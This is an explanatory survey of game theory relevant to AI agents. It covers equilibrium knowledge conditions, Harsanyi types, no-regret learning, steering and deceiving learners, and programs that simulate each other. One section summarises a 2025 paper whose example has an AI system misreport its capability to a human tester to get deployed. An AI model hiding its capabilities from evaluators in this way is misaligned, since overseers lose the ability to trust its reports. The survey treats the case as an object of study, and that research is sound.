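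In this case, neither player knows what the other will do, so Theorem A instead requires each to know what the other expects. It also shows only that the players' conjectures form an equilibrium, and their actual choices may not. In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability 3/4, and each knows that the other thinks so. Both are then indifferent between stag and hare, so one may hunt stag and the other hare, which is not an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some authors doubt the predictive value of Nash equilibrium for this reason.

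### Three players need more

With three players, two may disagree about what the third will do, and then it is unclear whose conjecture should count as the third player's mixed strategy. A player may also think the other two players' choices are linked, which separate mixed strategies can't represent. Theorem B adds two conditions to address both problems.

The first is a *common prior*, which means that the players' probabilities differ only because they have different information. The second is that the players' conjectures are common knowledge. If the players also know one another's payoffs and know that everyone is rational, then by Theorem B, for each player, all the others hold the same conjecture about what that player will do, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

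Together, the two conditions make the players' actions independent. When conjectures are common knowledge, a player's conjecture is the same whichever action that player takes. Under the common prior, the player's action therefore carries no information about what the others will do. The argument from Theorem A then applies to each player in turn.

One of Aumann and Brandenburger's games shows why both conditions are needed. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses west or east. If he chooses west, he gets 3 when the coins match and nothing when they differ. If he chooses east, he always gets 2. His choice doesn't affect the other two. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each play heads or tails with equal probability, so west gives Matt 1.5 on average and he chooses east.

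Now suppose Matt thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4. West is then worth 2.25 to him, so he chooses it. He still gives each coin an even chance of heads, as Rowena and Colin do for each other's coin, and both of them correctly expect him to choose west. Any two players therefore agree about what the third will do, and we can even suppose that everyone's rationality, payoffs and full conjectures are common knowledge. The shared conjectures still don't form an equilibrium, because Matt should choose east against two independent even mixes. The players have no common prior, since Matt thinks the coins are correlated, Rowena and Colin don't, and no difference in information can account for the disagreement.

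A second version of the example restores the common prior, but the players' conjectures are no longer common knowledge. Chance picks one of three situations, which Rowena and Colin can tell apart and Matt can't. In the middle situation, Matt's private information tells him that either the coins match in one situation or they differ in the next. The first possibility is three times as likely, so he again thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4. Rowena and Colin know this, so everyone knows everyone's conjectures. But Matt thinks they may be in a neighbouring situation, where Rowena and Colin would be unsure what he believed. That doubt is enough to keep the conjectures from forming a Nash equilibrium, and he still chooses west. By adding more situations, Aumann and Brandenburger can extend the knowledge to any finite number of levels, so that everyone knows that everyone knows the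 conjectures and so on, and the conjectures still don't form an equilibrium.

### Equilibrium by accident, and where the knowledge comes from

These conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that players can blunder into an equilibrium "without anybody knowing much of anything". For example, two cautious hunters who both choose hare because it guarantees a payoff of 3 are in equilibrium, although neither has considered what the other will do. An observer who sees equilibrium play therefore can't infer that the players knew each other's policies. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia also warns against the widespread idea that equilibrium depends on common knowledge of rationality. Rowena and Colin reached an equilibrium without such common knowledge, and Ann and Bob could still miss both pure equilibria when they had it.

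The theorems also don't explain how players come to know one another's choices or conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger describe their framework as a language for stating what players do and believe, and they don't use it to explain why players hold those beliefs. They do suggest one way a player might know another's conjecture. If a car buyer knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what those statistics are, she knows what he expects of her. They add that they "don't want to make too much of it".

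In a game where players choose at the same time, it seems odd to assume that they already know what the others are choosing. Tan and Werlang raised this difficulty in 1988, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the concern has since become more common. One reply is that the knowledge comes from outside the game, through history, culture or evolution. This works best for coordination games. For example, drivers know which side of the road others will use because they grew up in the same country. The reply is less helpful for two trading programs that have never interacted. Players who meet repeatedly might learn to predict one another, but only if they start with suitable beliefs. Programs that simulate each other to predict their choices can fall into an infinite regress.

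### Policies for situations that never arise

Nash's definition barely restricts what a policy prescribes for situations that play never reaches. Suppose the second hunter sees what the first has chosen before deciding. It is a Nash equilibrium if the first hunts hare and the second's policy is to hunt hare whatever the first does. But if the first hunted stag, the second would get 4 by joining in and only 3 by hunting hare. A first hunter who knows the second's payoffs and trusts them to be rational can work out that they would join in, without being told their policy, and will hunt stag. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, which requires the policies to be in equilibrium from every point the game could reach.

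Researchers still debate whether common knowledge of rationality leads to this kind of equilibrium in longer games. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued that the reasoning can undermine itself. If it implies that a rational player would never make a certain move, then an opponent who sees that move can no longer believe that everyone's rationality is common knowledge, and may change their plans. Aumann defended the result in 1995 with a model in which the players consider what they would do after such a move while knowing that nobody will make it. Others assume that, whatever has happened so far, the players commonly know that everyone will be rational from now on. Repeated mistakes give a player some reason to expect more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats the assumption as acceptable after a single surprise but less so when surprises are frequent or systematic.

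### Harsanyi's types

This becomes harder when players don't know one another's payoffs. In 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi published a solution that gives each player a *type*, which fixes that player's payoffs and beliefs. Chance draws everyone's type at the start, and each player sees only their own. This turns uncertainty about which game they are playing into uncertainty about a move by chance, which game theorists already knew how to handle.

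Suppose each hunter is ordinary with probability 0.8 and otherwise dislikes venison and always hunts hare. If an ordinary hunter expects other ordinary hunters to go for stag, stag is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, more than the 3 from hare. If the probability were 0.7, stag would be worth only 2.8, and hare would be better. The hunter therefore needs to know how common each type is, but not which type they are facing.

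Players also need to know what each type does. If ordinary hunters all hunt hare, then hare is the best choice however common they are, and this is an equilibrium too. Harsanyi's method replaces one unknown opponent with a random draw from several, so equilibrium still requires a best response to the way each of them plays. The method also usually assumes a common prior over the types. Aumann and Brandenburger's framework builds on Harsanyi's, but its types fix a player's action as well as the player's payoffs and beliefs, so it can describe players who are irrational or who wrongly predict one another.

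### Agents that disagree about which game they are playing

A common prior is a demanding assumption for AI agents, which may be mistaken about their own situation. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) studies games without a common prior. (A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is a graph of the decisions, chance events and payoffs in a game.) Its main example is a human who tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, while the AI wrongly believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities.

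The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI reports either high or low capability and wants the human to deploy it. In reality, the human can see the true capability, gains 1 from deploying an honest system and loses 5 from deploying a dishonest one. The AI believes that the human sees only its report, gains 1 from deploying a low-capability system and loses 5 from deploying a high-capability one. It also believes that this version of the game is common knowledge.

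In the real game, the AI's best policy is to tell the truth. In the game the AI thinks it is playing, there is an equilibrium in which the AI always reports low capability and the human deploys it when it does. The human would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying, which is more than zero. If the AI follows this policy in the real game, then whenever its capability is high, it hides this and the human refuses to deploy it. This combination of policies is not an equilibrium of either game.

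No common prior could produce these beliefs. The AI has the same information whichever game is real, so if a common prior gave the real game any chance, the AI would have to give it some chance too. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that the situations a common prior can produce are "a set of measure zero" among all possible ones, so cases like this one are common in theory.

Nash equilibria still exist in this framework when the game is finite and the agents remember their past moves and observations, but some are hard to justify. The human is certain that the game the AI imagines isn't real, so in an equilibrium the human's policy for that game can be anything, even choosing at random. The AI would then have to expect random behaviour from someone it believes to be rational.

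Foxabbott and colleagues propose replacing equilibrium with reasoning of finite depth. The calculation starts at the bottom of a chain of beliefs, where one agent treats the other's policy as fixed, and works upwards by finding a best response at each level. In their example, the AI believes that the human expects truthful reports. The best response for the human it imagines is to deploy the AI only if it reports low capability, so the AI's best response is always to report low capability. The real human, who understands what the AI is thinking, deploys it only when the report is true.

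This gives a prediction without requiring the agents to know each other's actual policies, but someone has to specify the beliefs and the policy at the bottom of the chain. If the AI instead believed that the human expected it to report the opposite of the truth, the imagined human would deploy it only after it reported high capability. The AI would then always report high capability, and the real human would refuse to deploy it nine times out of ten instead of one time in ten.

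## From 1956: learning rules that need no model of the opponent

Finite-depth reasoning still starts from an assumption about how the other player behaves. A player who meets the same opponent many times can use the record of play instead. In 1956 and 1957, the American statisticians David Blackwell and James Hannan published rules for doing this without a theory of why the opponent made those moves. Against any opponent, a player who follows such a rule over many rounds earns nearly as much on average as the best single action would have earned against the same moves.

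The shortfall is the player's *regret*. Write *a*_t and *b*_t for the actions that the player and the opponent take in round *t*. Over *T* rounds,

regret = max_a Σ_t *u*(*a*, *b*_t) − Σ_t *u*(*a*_t, *b*_t).

A rule is *no-regret* if its expected regret per round falls towards zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows, whatever the opponent does. Total regret usually keeps growing, but more slowly than *T*.

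### Playing against the past

The simplest way to use the record is to choose whichever action would have earned the most so far. Game theorists call this *fictitious play*, and computer scientists call it *follow the leader*. In matching pennies, a player who wants the coins to match would show whichever side the opponent has shown more often.

An opponent who knows this rule can predict the player's choice and show the other side every time, so the player earns nothing. Over 100 rounds the opponent shows one side at least 50 times, so always choosing that side would have earned the player at least 50. Any rule that never randomises has the same weakness. Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, observe that every rule with Blackwell's and Hannan's guarantee must randomise in some situations.

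*A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes Hannan's remedy as a smoothed best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. When two actions have done about equally well, the player might choose either, so the opponent can't profit much from knowing which is slightly ahead. Few people noticed Hannan's 1957 results, perhaps because of what Gilliland and Ramamoorthi call his "cryptic writing style", and computer scientists rediscovered them in the 1990s.

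Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, took a more geometric approach to repeated games, in which each round produces a list of numbers instead of a single payoff. The player tries to push the average list into a target set whatever the opponent does, a goal called *approachability*. When this is applied to regret, the list has one entry for each action, equal to what that action would have earned minus what the player earned. The target is the set of lists with no positive entries.

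One rule that reaches this target chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, ignoring actions whose regret is negative. Suppose that in 20 rounds of matching pennies the opponent has shown heads 12 times and tails 8 times, and the player has won 6 times. The regret is 6 for heads and 2 for tails, so the player now shows heads with probability 3/4. If the opponent shows heads, the regret for heads rises by 1/4 on average and that for tails falls by 3/4. If the opponent shows tails, the regret for heads falls by 1/4 on average and that for tails rises by 3/4. Weighted by the current regrets, the changes cancel in both cases, so the opponent can't systematically push the player further from the target. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method behind several poker programs, uses a rule like this at each decision point.

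With *N* actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, this rule's regret over *T* rounds is at most √(*TN*). This follows from a more general bound that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) prove in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. For 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, the limit is about 141.

### Multiplicative weights

Another rule is just as simple and has a better guarantee. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, adapted it to repeated games from an earlier method for combining predictions. The rule keeps a weight for each action and, for payoffs between 0 and 1, works as follows:

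1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose each action with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, find out what each action would have earned, and multiply its weight by *e*^(η × payoff), where η is a small positive number called the *learning rate*.
4. Return to step 2.

The proof of its regret bound compares two estimates of the total weight. Let *G** be the total payoff of the best fixed action and *G* the learner's expected total payoff. After *T* rounds, the best action alone has weight *e*^(η*G**), so the total is at least that. The total starts at *N*, and in each round it grows by a factor of at most *e*^(η*g* + η²/8), where *g* is the learner's expected payoff in that round. The final total is therefore at most *N* *e*^(η*G* + η²*T*/8). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

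*G** − *G* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The first term is large if the learner adjusts too slowly, and the second is large if it reacts too strongly to each round. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which gives

expected regret ≤ √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

For 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, η is about 0.024, so an action's weight rises by about 2.4% after each round it would have won. The expected regret is at most about 59. Suppose the opponent shows heads 70% of the time. Always showing heads would earn 7,000 on average, so the learner, without being told anything about the opponent, earns at least 6,941 on average, or 0.694 a round. An even mix would earn 0.5 a round. If the opponent has shown heads 70 times in the first 100 rounds, the learner shows heads with probability 0.72. If the opponent has shown heads 350 times in the first 500, the probability is 0.99.

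The guarantee is weaker when the opponent's habits change. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time for 5,000 rounds and then tails 70% of the time for another 5,000, each fixed action earns about 5,000, so the bound guarantees only about 4,941. A player who knew the opponent's policy, including the switch, would earn 7,000.

The number of actions matters surprisingly little. With 1,000 actions instead of two, the bound rises from 59 to about 186. A learner who doesn't know how long the game will last can let η shrink as play goes on, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show roughly doubles the bound, to 118 in this case. It is harder to learn if the player sees only its own payoff and not what the other actions would have earned. This is called *bandit* feedback, after slot machines. EXP3, a version of multiplicative weights for this case, has a regret bound of about 312 for two actions and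 10,000 rounds. (In matching pennies this makes no difference, since a player who knows the rules can work out from a win or a loss what the other side would have earned.)

### Low regret and the value of the game

A learning rule with low regret helps in three cases where, according to Freund and Schapire, a player may be unable or unwilling to compute a minimax strategy. The payoff table may be unknown, it may be too large, or the opponent may not be trying to do as much harm as possible.

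In any two-player zero-sum game, a no-regret learner earns an average of at least roughly the game's value per round. A maximin strategy has an expected payoff of at least the value in every round, whatever the opponent does. That expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of individual actions, so the best fixed action must earn at least as much as the maximin strategy over all rounds. The learner's average payoff is therefore at least the value minus its regret per round.

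The earlier top-and-bottom game has a value of 1/7, or about 0.143. Its payoffs run from −2 to 3, a range of 5 rather than 1, so the regret bound for 10,000 rounds is five times as large, about 294, or 0.029 a round. A row player using multiplicative weights therefore averages at least 0.113 a round against any opponent. Against a column player who picks left and right equally often, the learner averages at least 0.97, close to the 1 it would earn by always choosing top. The learner accepts a slightly lower guarantee and gets most of what it could gain by exploiting a careless opponent.

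If both players have low regret, their average play also comes close to solving the game. Suppose that after many rounds the row player's regret is at most ε₁ a round and the column player's is at most ε₂. Against the column player's average mix, the row player could have earned at most ε₁ a round more than they did. Against the row player's average mix, the column player could have reduced the row player's earnings by at most ε₂ a round. So each average mix guarantees its player the value of the game to within ε₁ + ε₂. Freund and Schapire used a similar argument to give a short new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. The mixes that the players use from round to round can keep circling while their averages converge.

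In games that are not zero-sum, low regret leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player their part, and no player who has heard their part would gain by choosing another action as long as the others follow theirs. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* requires only that no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing their part. When all players have low regret, the frequencies of the action combinations they play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The players' shared history coordinates their actions in place of a mediator.

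Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors never tie, and the other six outcomes occur equally often. Each player breaks even, and no fixed throw would do better, so neither has any regret. But whenever a player throws rock, the opponent has thrown paper or scissors with equal probability. Scissors would have beaten paper and tied with scissors, so the player would have done better by replacing every rock with scissors. *Swap regret* measures how much a player would have gained from the best set of such replacements. If all players have low swap regret, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which does not include this pattern.

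A correlated equilibrium can be better for everyone than a mixed Nash equilibrium. If the two agents in Tennenholtz's message game took turns on the fast line, worth 100, and the slow line, worth 80, they would average 90 each, compared with about 66.7 in the mixed equilibrium. No-regret learning does not guarantee that they will reach this arrangement, because many other patterns are also correlated equilibria.

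### Why learning may miss a Nash equilibrium

Game theorists also looked for simple learning rules that would always lead players to a Nash equilibrium. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) explained why this search had had little success. They call a process *uncoupled* if how each player adjusts their strategy doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. The adjustment may depend on the player's own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, and it need not be rational in any sense.

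Their theorem covers processes in which strategies change smoothly, without randomness, and in response only to the current strategies. No uncoupled process of this kind can guarantee convergence to a stable Nash equilibrium, even in a small family of similar games that each have exactly one equilibrium.

One of their examples has three players in a circle. Each chooses between two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 0.5. A slight change to the third player's payoffs moves the first player's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.52 and leaves the other two at 0.5. A successful process must keep the first player at 0.52 in the changed game. Because the first player's adjustments can't depend on the third player's payoffs, the process must also keep the first player at 0.52 in the original game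 when the other two are at 0.5. The same argument applies to all three players. Near the equilibrium, then, no player corrects their own small deviations, which implies that some disturbances don't die out.

Aumann and Brandenburger showed that rational players who know their own payoffs and the others' choices must be in equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that players in an uncoupled process have exactly this information and may still never reach equilibrium. They conclude that converging to an equilibrium is harder than being in one.

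Despite the theorem, uncoupled processes converge in some special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, because a player can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own. Uncoupled processes can also reach correlated equilibria in general games. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must appear either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

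*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that uncoupled players can also find an equilibrium if they experiment at random and have some memory. If the game has a pure equilibrium, they only need to remember the last two rounds. For example, a player could repeat their action if every player made the same choice in both rounds and the player's own action was a best response to the others, and otherwise choose at random. Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they will stay there. This may take a very long time. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions, so if only one is an equilibrium, it takes about a million rounds of random choices, on average, to hit it twice in a row.

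Some search rules use even less information, only the player's own actions and payoffs. One is regret testing, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young published in 2006 and described as "learning to play Nash equilibrium without knowing you have an opponent". Players who follow such rules can reach equilibrium without knowing one another's policies or payoffs, but the rules don't make the search fast.

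### When low regret is the wrong goal

Regret compares a player's earnings with what another action would have earned against *the same moves* by the opponent. The comparison is misleading if the opponent would have responded to that action with different moves.

In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against grim trigger, without discounting, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The opponent cooperates once and defects 99 times. Always cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 3, so the player has no regret. A player who always cooperates earns 300, because the opponent keeps cooperating, but has a regret of 200, since always defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. Measured by regret, always cooperating therefore looks much worse than always defecting, even though it earns almost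 three times as much.

Multiplicative weights does badly here. Defection earns 1 or 2 more than cooperation whatever the opponent does in a round, so the weight on defection keeps growing relative to the weight on cooperation. The learner defects in the first round half the time, and a single defection permanently ends the opponent's cooperation.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to the player, because it compares the player's results with what other actions would have earned if the opponent had still responded to the original ones. They add that a learner could keep its regret low by finding an action that provokes the opponent into making every action equally bad, since no alternative would then do better.

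They propose *policy regret* instead. Write *b*_t(*a*) for what the opponent would have done in round *t* if the player had chosen *a* in every round. Then

policy regret = max_a Σ_t *u*(*a*, *b*_t(*a*)) − Σ_t *u*(*a*_t, *b*_t).

Against grim trigger, constant cooperation has no policy regret and constant defection has a policy regret of 300 − 104 = 196. Policy regret equals ordinary regret if the opponent's moves don't depend on the player's. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) ask whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. It doesn't always, because constant cooperation against grim trigger has a policy regret of zero and an ordinary regret of 200.

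No learning rule can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent who reacts only to the player's first action. Suppose the player has two actions and is at least as likely to start with the first as with the second. If the player starts with the first action, the opponent sets the reward for every action to 0 from then on. Otherwise, the opponent sets it to 1. The player therefore gets nothing after the first round at least half the time, although always choosing the second action would have given the maximum reward. Ordinary regret is zero in both cases, because after the first round all actions give the same reward. A player who knew the opponent's policy would start with the second action, but a player who has to learn it from experience can only do so after the first action has fixed all later rewards.

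Learning becomes possible again if the opponent's memory is limited. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's method makes an ordinary learning rule repeat each action for a block of rounds, then gives it the average payoff for the block. If the opponent remembers only the player's last *m* moves, after the first *m* rounds of a block it responds as if the player had always chosen that action. The average is therefore roughly what the action would earn in the long run.

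Suppose a learner plays against tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's previous move, and keeps the same action for blocks of ten rounds. A block of defection averages 1.4 per round after a block of cooperation and 1 after another block of defection. A block of cooperation averages 2.7 after defection and 3 after cooperation. By comparing blocks, the learner can see that cooperation earns more. Using blocks slows learning because it provides fewer separate observations. The guaranteed policy regret grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), while the ordinary regret of the underlying rule grows in proportion to √*T*. The method doesn't help against grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection.

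### Opponents who know the learning rule

A learning rule is a policy, and an opponent who knows it can plan accordingly. In the message game, an opponent could use the fast line in every round. The learner would soon settle on the slow line, because it yields 80 and the fast line only 50, and the opponent would then get 100 a round. The opponent has chosen this outcome, although the learner's 80 is still more than the 66.7 it could guarantee by playing safe.

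This resembles a game in which one player announces a mixed strategy and the other responds to it. The most the first player can earn, if the other breaks ties in the first player's favour, is called the *Stackelberg value*. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an opponent facing any no-regret learner can earn at least about this much per round. They also studied *mean-based* learners, such as multiplicative weights, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best. If such a learner has only two actions, the opponent can't earn appreciably more than the Stackelberg value. If it has three, the opponent can in some games earn more per round on average, however long the game lasts. The opponent can do this by first playing so that one of the learner's actions accumulates a high total payoff, then changing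 its own behaviour and profiting until the learner switches to another action.

Learners can protect themselves by aiming for low swap regret. According to earlier work summarised in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract almost all of the gains from trade, but an opponent facing a learner with low swap regret can't earn appreciably more than the Stackelberg value. Steering is also less reliable when there are several learners. In an example from *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), an opponent facing two no-regret learners earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value, although it can still guarantee a weaker version of that value.

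An opponent can gain more by misleading a cruder learner. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose choices depend only on how often the opponent has taken each action, especially those that use follow the leader. It defines the *deception bonus* as how much more the opponent earns from the best possible sequence of actions than from announcing and following the best fixed mixed strategy.

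One of their examples is matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, in which the learner wants to match and can also abstain. Abstaining gives the opponent nothing and the learner a tiny positive payoff. An opponent who announces a fixed mix can't earn more than 0 a round, because the learner would respond to any bias. But if the learner follows the leader, the opponent can do better by alternating between tails and heads. When heads and tails are level, the learner abstains because abstaining has the best record. When tails is one ahead, the learner shows tails just as the opponent switches to heads. After the first two rounds, the opponent wins every second round and loses none, so it earns about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

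Randomising and changing the probabilities gradually would prevent nearly all of this loss. With three actions and payoffs spanning 2 units, multiplicative weights has regret of at most about 148 over 10,000 rounds. Always abstaining would earn slightly more than 0, so the learner loses at most about 148 in total, whatever the opponent does. The learner is protected because the game is almost zero-sum, and in a zero-sum game the opponent can gain only what the learner loses.

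Finding the best deception can be hard even for a player who knows the learner's rule. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even approximating the best payoff against follow the leader is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games. This means that no efficient method works for all games unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. They give exact methods for games with few actions or learners with short memories, and another method for learning to deceive when the learner's rule is unknown. In some games, deception gains nothing. For example, if one of the learner's actions is best whatever the opponent does, no history of play will make a learner that follows the leader abandon it.

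The opponent may also have to discover how the learner behaves. Earlier work had shown that against some no-regret learners, finding a nearly optimal Stackelberg strategy may take a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the opponent's number of actions. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) give the opponent a machine-learning model that either simulates the learner's responses or predicts the learner's payoffs. They prove that in a large class of games, the number of interactions grows only polynomially if the simulator is sufficiently accurate.

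The player may not know whether the advice is accurate. Ideally, the player would earn nearly the Stackelberg value when the predicted payoffs are about right and still have low regret when they are wrong, but Handina and colleagues prove that no player can guarantee both in general. One reason is that a Stackelberg strategy may require an action that isn't a best response to what the learner ends up doing, so a player who sticks to it accumulates regret. They do find a method that always earns at least as much as the player would get in some coarse correlated equilibrium, and sometimes more.

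### Longer games and missing information

Many games have a changing state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. In a *Markov game*, the current state and the players' actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A player might repeat the whole game for many episodes while seeing only the states and its own payoffs, not its opponent's actions.

Low regret is then much harder to achieve. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2021 result that for *K* episodes of *H* steps each, the worst-case regret is at least of the order of √(2^*H* × *K*) or *K*, whichever is smaller. With 20 steps, 2^*H* is about a million, so a learner may need far more than a million episodes before its regret per episode becomes small. Researchers have usually responded by comparing the learner with the value of the game instead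 of the best fixed policy. Regret by this standard can grow as slowly as *K*^(2/3), but a learner that meets the standard may earn no more than it would by playing safe, even against a weak opponent.

Liu and colleagues propose a standard that depends on how the opponent actually behaves. They compute the value of a game in which, at each state, the opponent may use only the policies it used there during the episodes. If the opponent never changes its policy, regret against this standard is the same as ordinary regret, and their algorithm's regret grows in proportion to √*K*, apart from logarithmic factors. If the opponent changes constantly, the rate rises to at most *K*^(2/3). The algorithm does not require knowing in advance how much the opponent's policy varies or how often it switches. The learner can therefore exploit a predictable opponent and still earn close to the game's value against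 an unpredictable one. It is not known whether any algorithm can improve on the *K*^(2/3) rate in the worst case.

A player can sometimes learn to play well without seeing any payoffs. In 2010, Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz studied symmetric zero-sum games, in which swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs. Their learner sees the opponent's actions but never finds out who won, while the opponent may know everything about the game. The learner randomises so that each combination of actions occurs about as often as its mirror image. If it throws rock against paper as often as paper against rock, the payoffs cancel, whichever of the two wins. Its average payoff therefore approaches 0, the value of any such game. Simply copying the opponent's last action would not achieve this, because in rock-paper-scissors the opponent could throw paper after rock, scissors after paper and rock after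 scissors, and win every time.

*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) extends this to symmetric Markov games by applying the copying method separately at each state, using Blackwell's approachability. The learner doesn't need to know how actions affect the next state. The paper also proves that the method is within a constant factor of the best possible. But the method guarantees only a draw. Against someone who always throws rock, the copying learner also ends up throwing rock nearly every time, because it cannot discover that paper wins.

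## From 1987: opponents that no program can predict or answer optimally

A no-regret learner doesn't try to work out why the opponent behaves as it does. If the opponent is a program, reading and running its code seems like a more direct approach. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, considered a player whose opponents can read his full description, as if it were "written on his forehead". The second part, from 1988, models rational players as computing machines. Such players can still fail to predict each other, and even one that can predict its opponent perfectly may be unable to find a best response.

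A policy is *computable* if some program can take any history, output the policy's next action and stop. "Program" here means a program for a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. No computer, however fast, can follow an uncomputable policy.

### More policies than programs

Most policies are uncomputable. In matching pennies, the policy of a player who ignores the opponent and never randomises is an endless sequence of heads and tails. Every program is a finite text, so we can list all the programs that produce such sequences, starting with the shortest. We can then define a new sequence that differs from the first program's in round 1, from the second program's in round 2, and so on. No program produces this new sequence. In mathematical terms, there are only *countably* many programs but *uncountably* many policies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues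 (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that each sequence encodes a number between 0 and 1, and that almost all such numbers are uncomputable.

This matters less than it may seem to, because an opponent that is a program has a computable policy by definition. A player who tosses a fair coin in every round also has one, since "heads with probability 0.5" is easy to compute. The sequence of tosses is almost certainly uncomputable, but it is the outcome of the policy, not the policy itself.

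### Two programs that simulate each other

Ariel Rubinstein develops Binmore's idea in *Computability Constraints in Games*, a chapter of his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998). Each player is a program that receives the other program's code and outputs an action. Rubinstein stresses that this is a very strong assumption. In an equilibrium, by contrast, players may know how others behave just from watching them for a long time.

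Suppose two such programs play matching pennies. Each runs the other's program to see which side it will show. The matcher then shows the same side, and the evader shows the opposite side. To run the evader, the matcher has to run the evader's simulation of the matcher, which contains another simulation of the evader, and so on without end, so neither program ever shows a coin.

A better method of prediction can't solve this problem for every opponent, because every matcher that always stops loses to some evader. The evader can include a copy of the matcher, run it on the evader's own code, and show the opposite side from the matcher. (A program can reconstruct its own code.) Likewise, every evader that always stops loses to some matcher, which can run a copy of the evader on the matcher's own code and show the same side.

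The rules of a game don't usually cover what happens when a player never reaches a decision. Rubinstein therefore gives each player a *default action*, which the player takes if the program runs forever or outputs something meaningless. If both defaults are heads, a matcher that simulates the evader always wins. When the evader's program stops, the matcher copies the result. When it doesn't, the matcher's simulation runs forever too, so both players show heads. If the evader's default is tails, the evader can win every time by simulating the matcher and playing the opposite.

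Rubinstein shows more generally that if the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program that always chooses a best response to the other's action. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters who both hunt hare by default can each simulate the other and copy the result. If one hunter's default were stag and the other's were hare, neither would have such a program. Defaults also matter in practice because real programs have deadlines. If a trading program is still calculating when the market closes, it makes no trade, so not trading is its default action.

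Rubinstein doubts that these impossibility results reveal much about the limits of rationality. He expects more insight from simpler limits on time, program size and what players can observe. Later researchers avoided the regress by letting each simulation stop at random or by giving all the players a shared oracle.

### Matching pennies between learning machines

The contest between a matcher and an evader is older than Binmore's essay. According to *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016), Scriven used it to argue that humans are inherently unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson replied with an argument that implicitly depends on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can solve it in every case.

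Brand and Dowe study a version with infinitely many rounds. Before play begins, each player chooses a program, possibly at random. Each program's only input is the record of which earlier rounds it won. A player's payoff is the long-run share of rounds won.

If every program must always stop, the game has no Nash equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Suppose the evader chooses a program at random and the matcher knows the probabilities. Because there are countably many programs, some finite list, perhaps a million long, includes the evader's choice with probability 0.99. The matcher can store this list and imitate the first program on it, moving to the next whenever the matcher loses a round. If the evader's program is on the list, the matcher loses fewer than a million rounds and wins all the others. The evader can do the same to a matcher by playing the opposite of each imitated move.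 In von Neumann's finite games, a player can choose a mix that gives no advantage to an opponent who learns it, but here an opponent who knows the mix can beat any mix almost completely.

The result changes if programs may run forever and the rules count this as tails. The matcher can then work through the list of *all* programs, imitating program *d* after it has lost *d* rounds. If the evader is using program 5,000, the matcher loses at most 5,000 rounds. If the program it imitates runs forever, so does the matcher, and both players show tails. The evader can't use the same method in reverse, because it would have to show heads whenever the imitated program ran forever, and it can't tell a program that will never stop from one that is slow.

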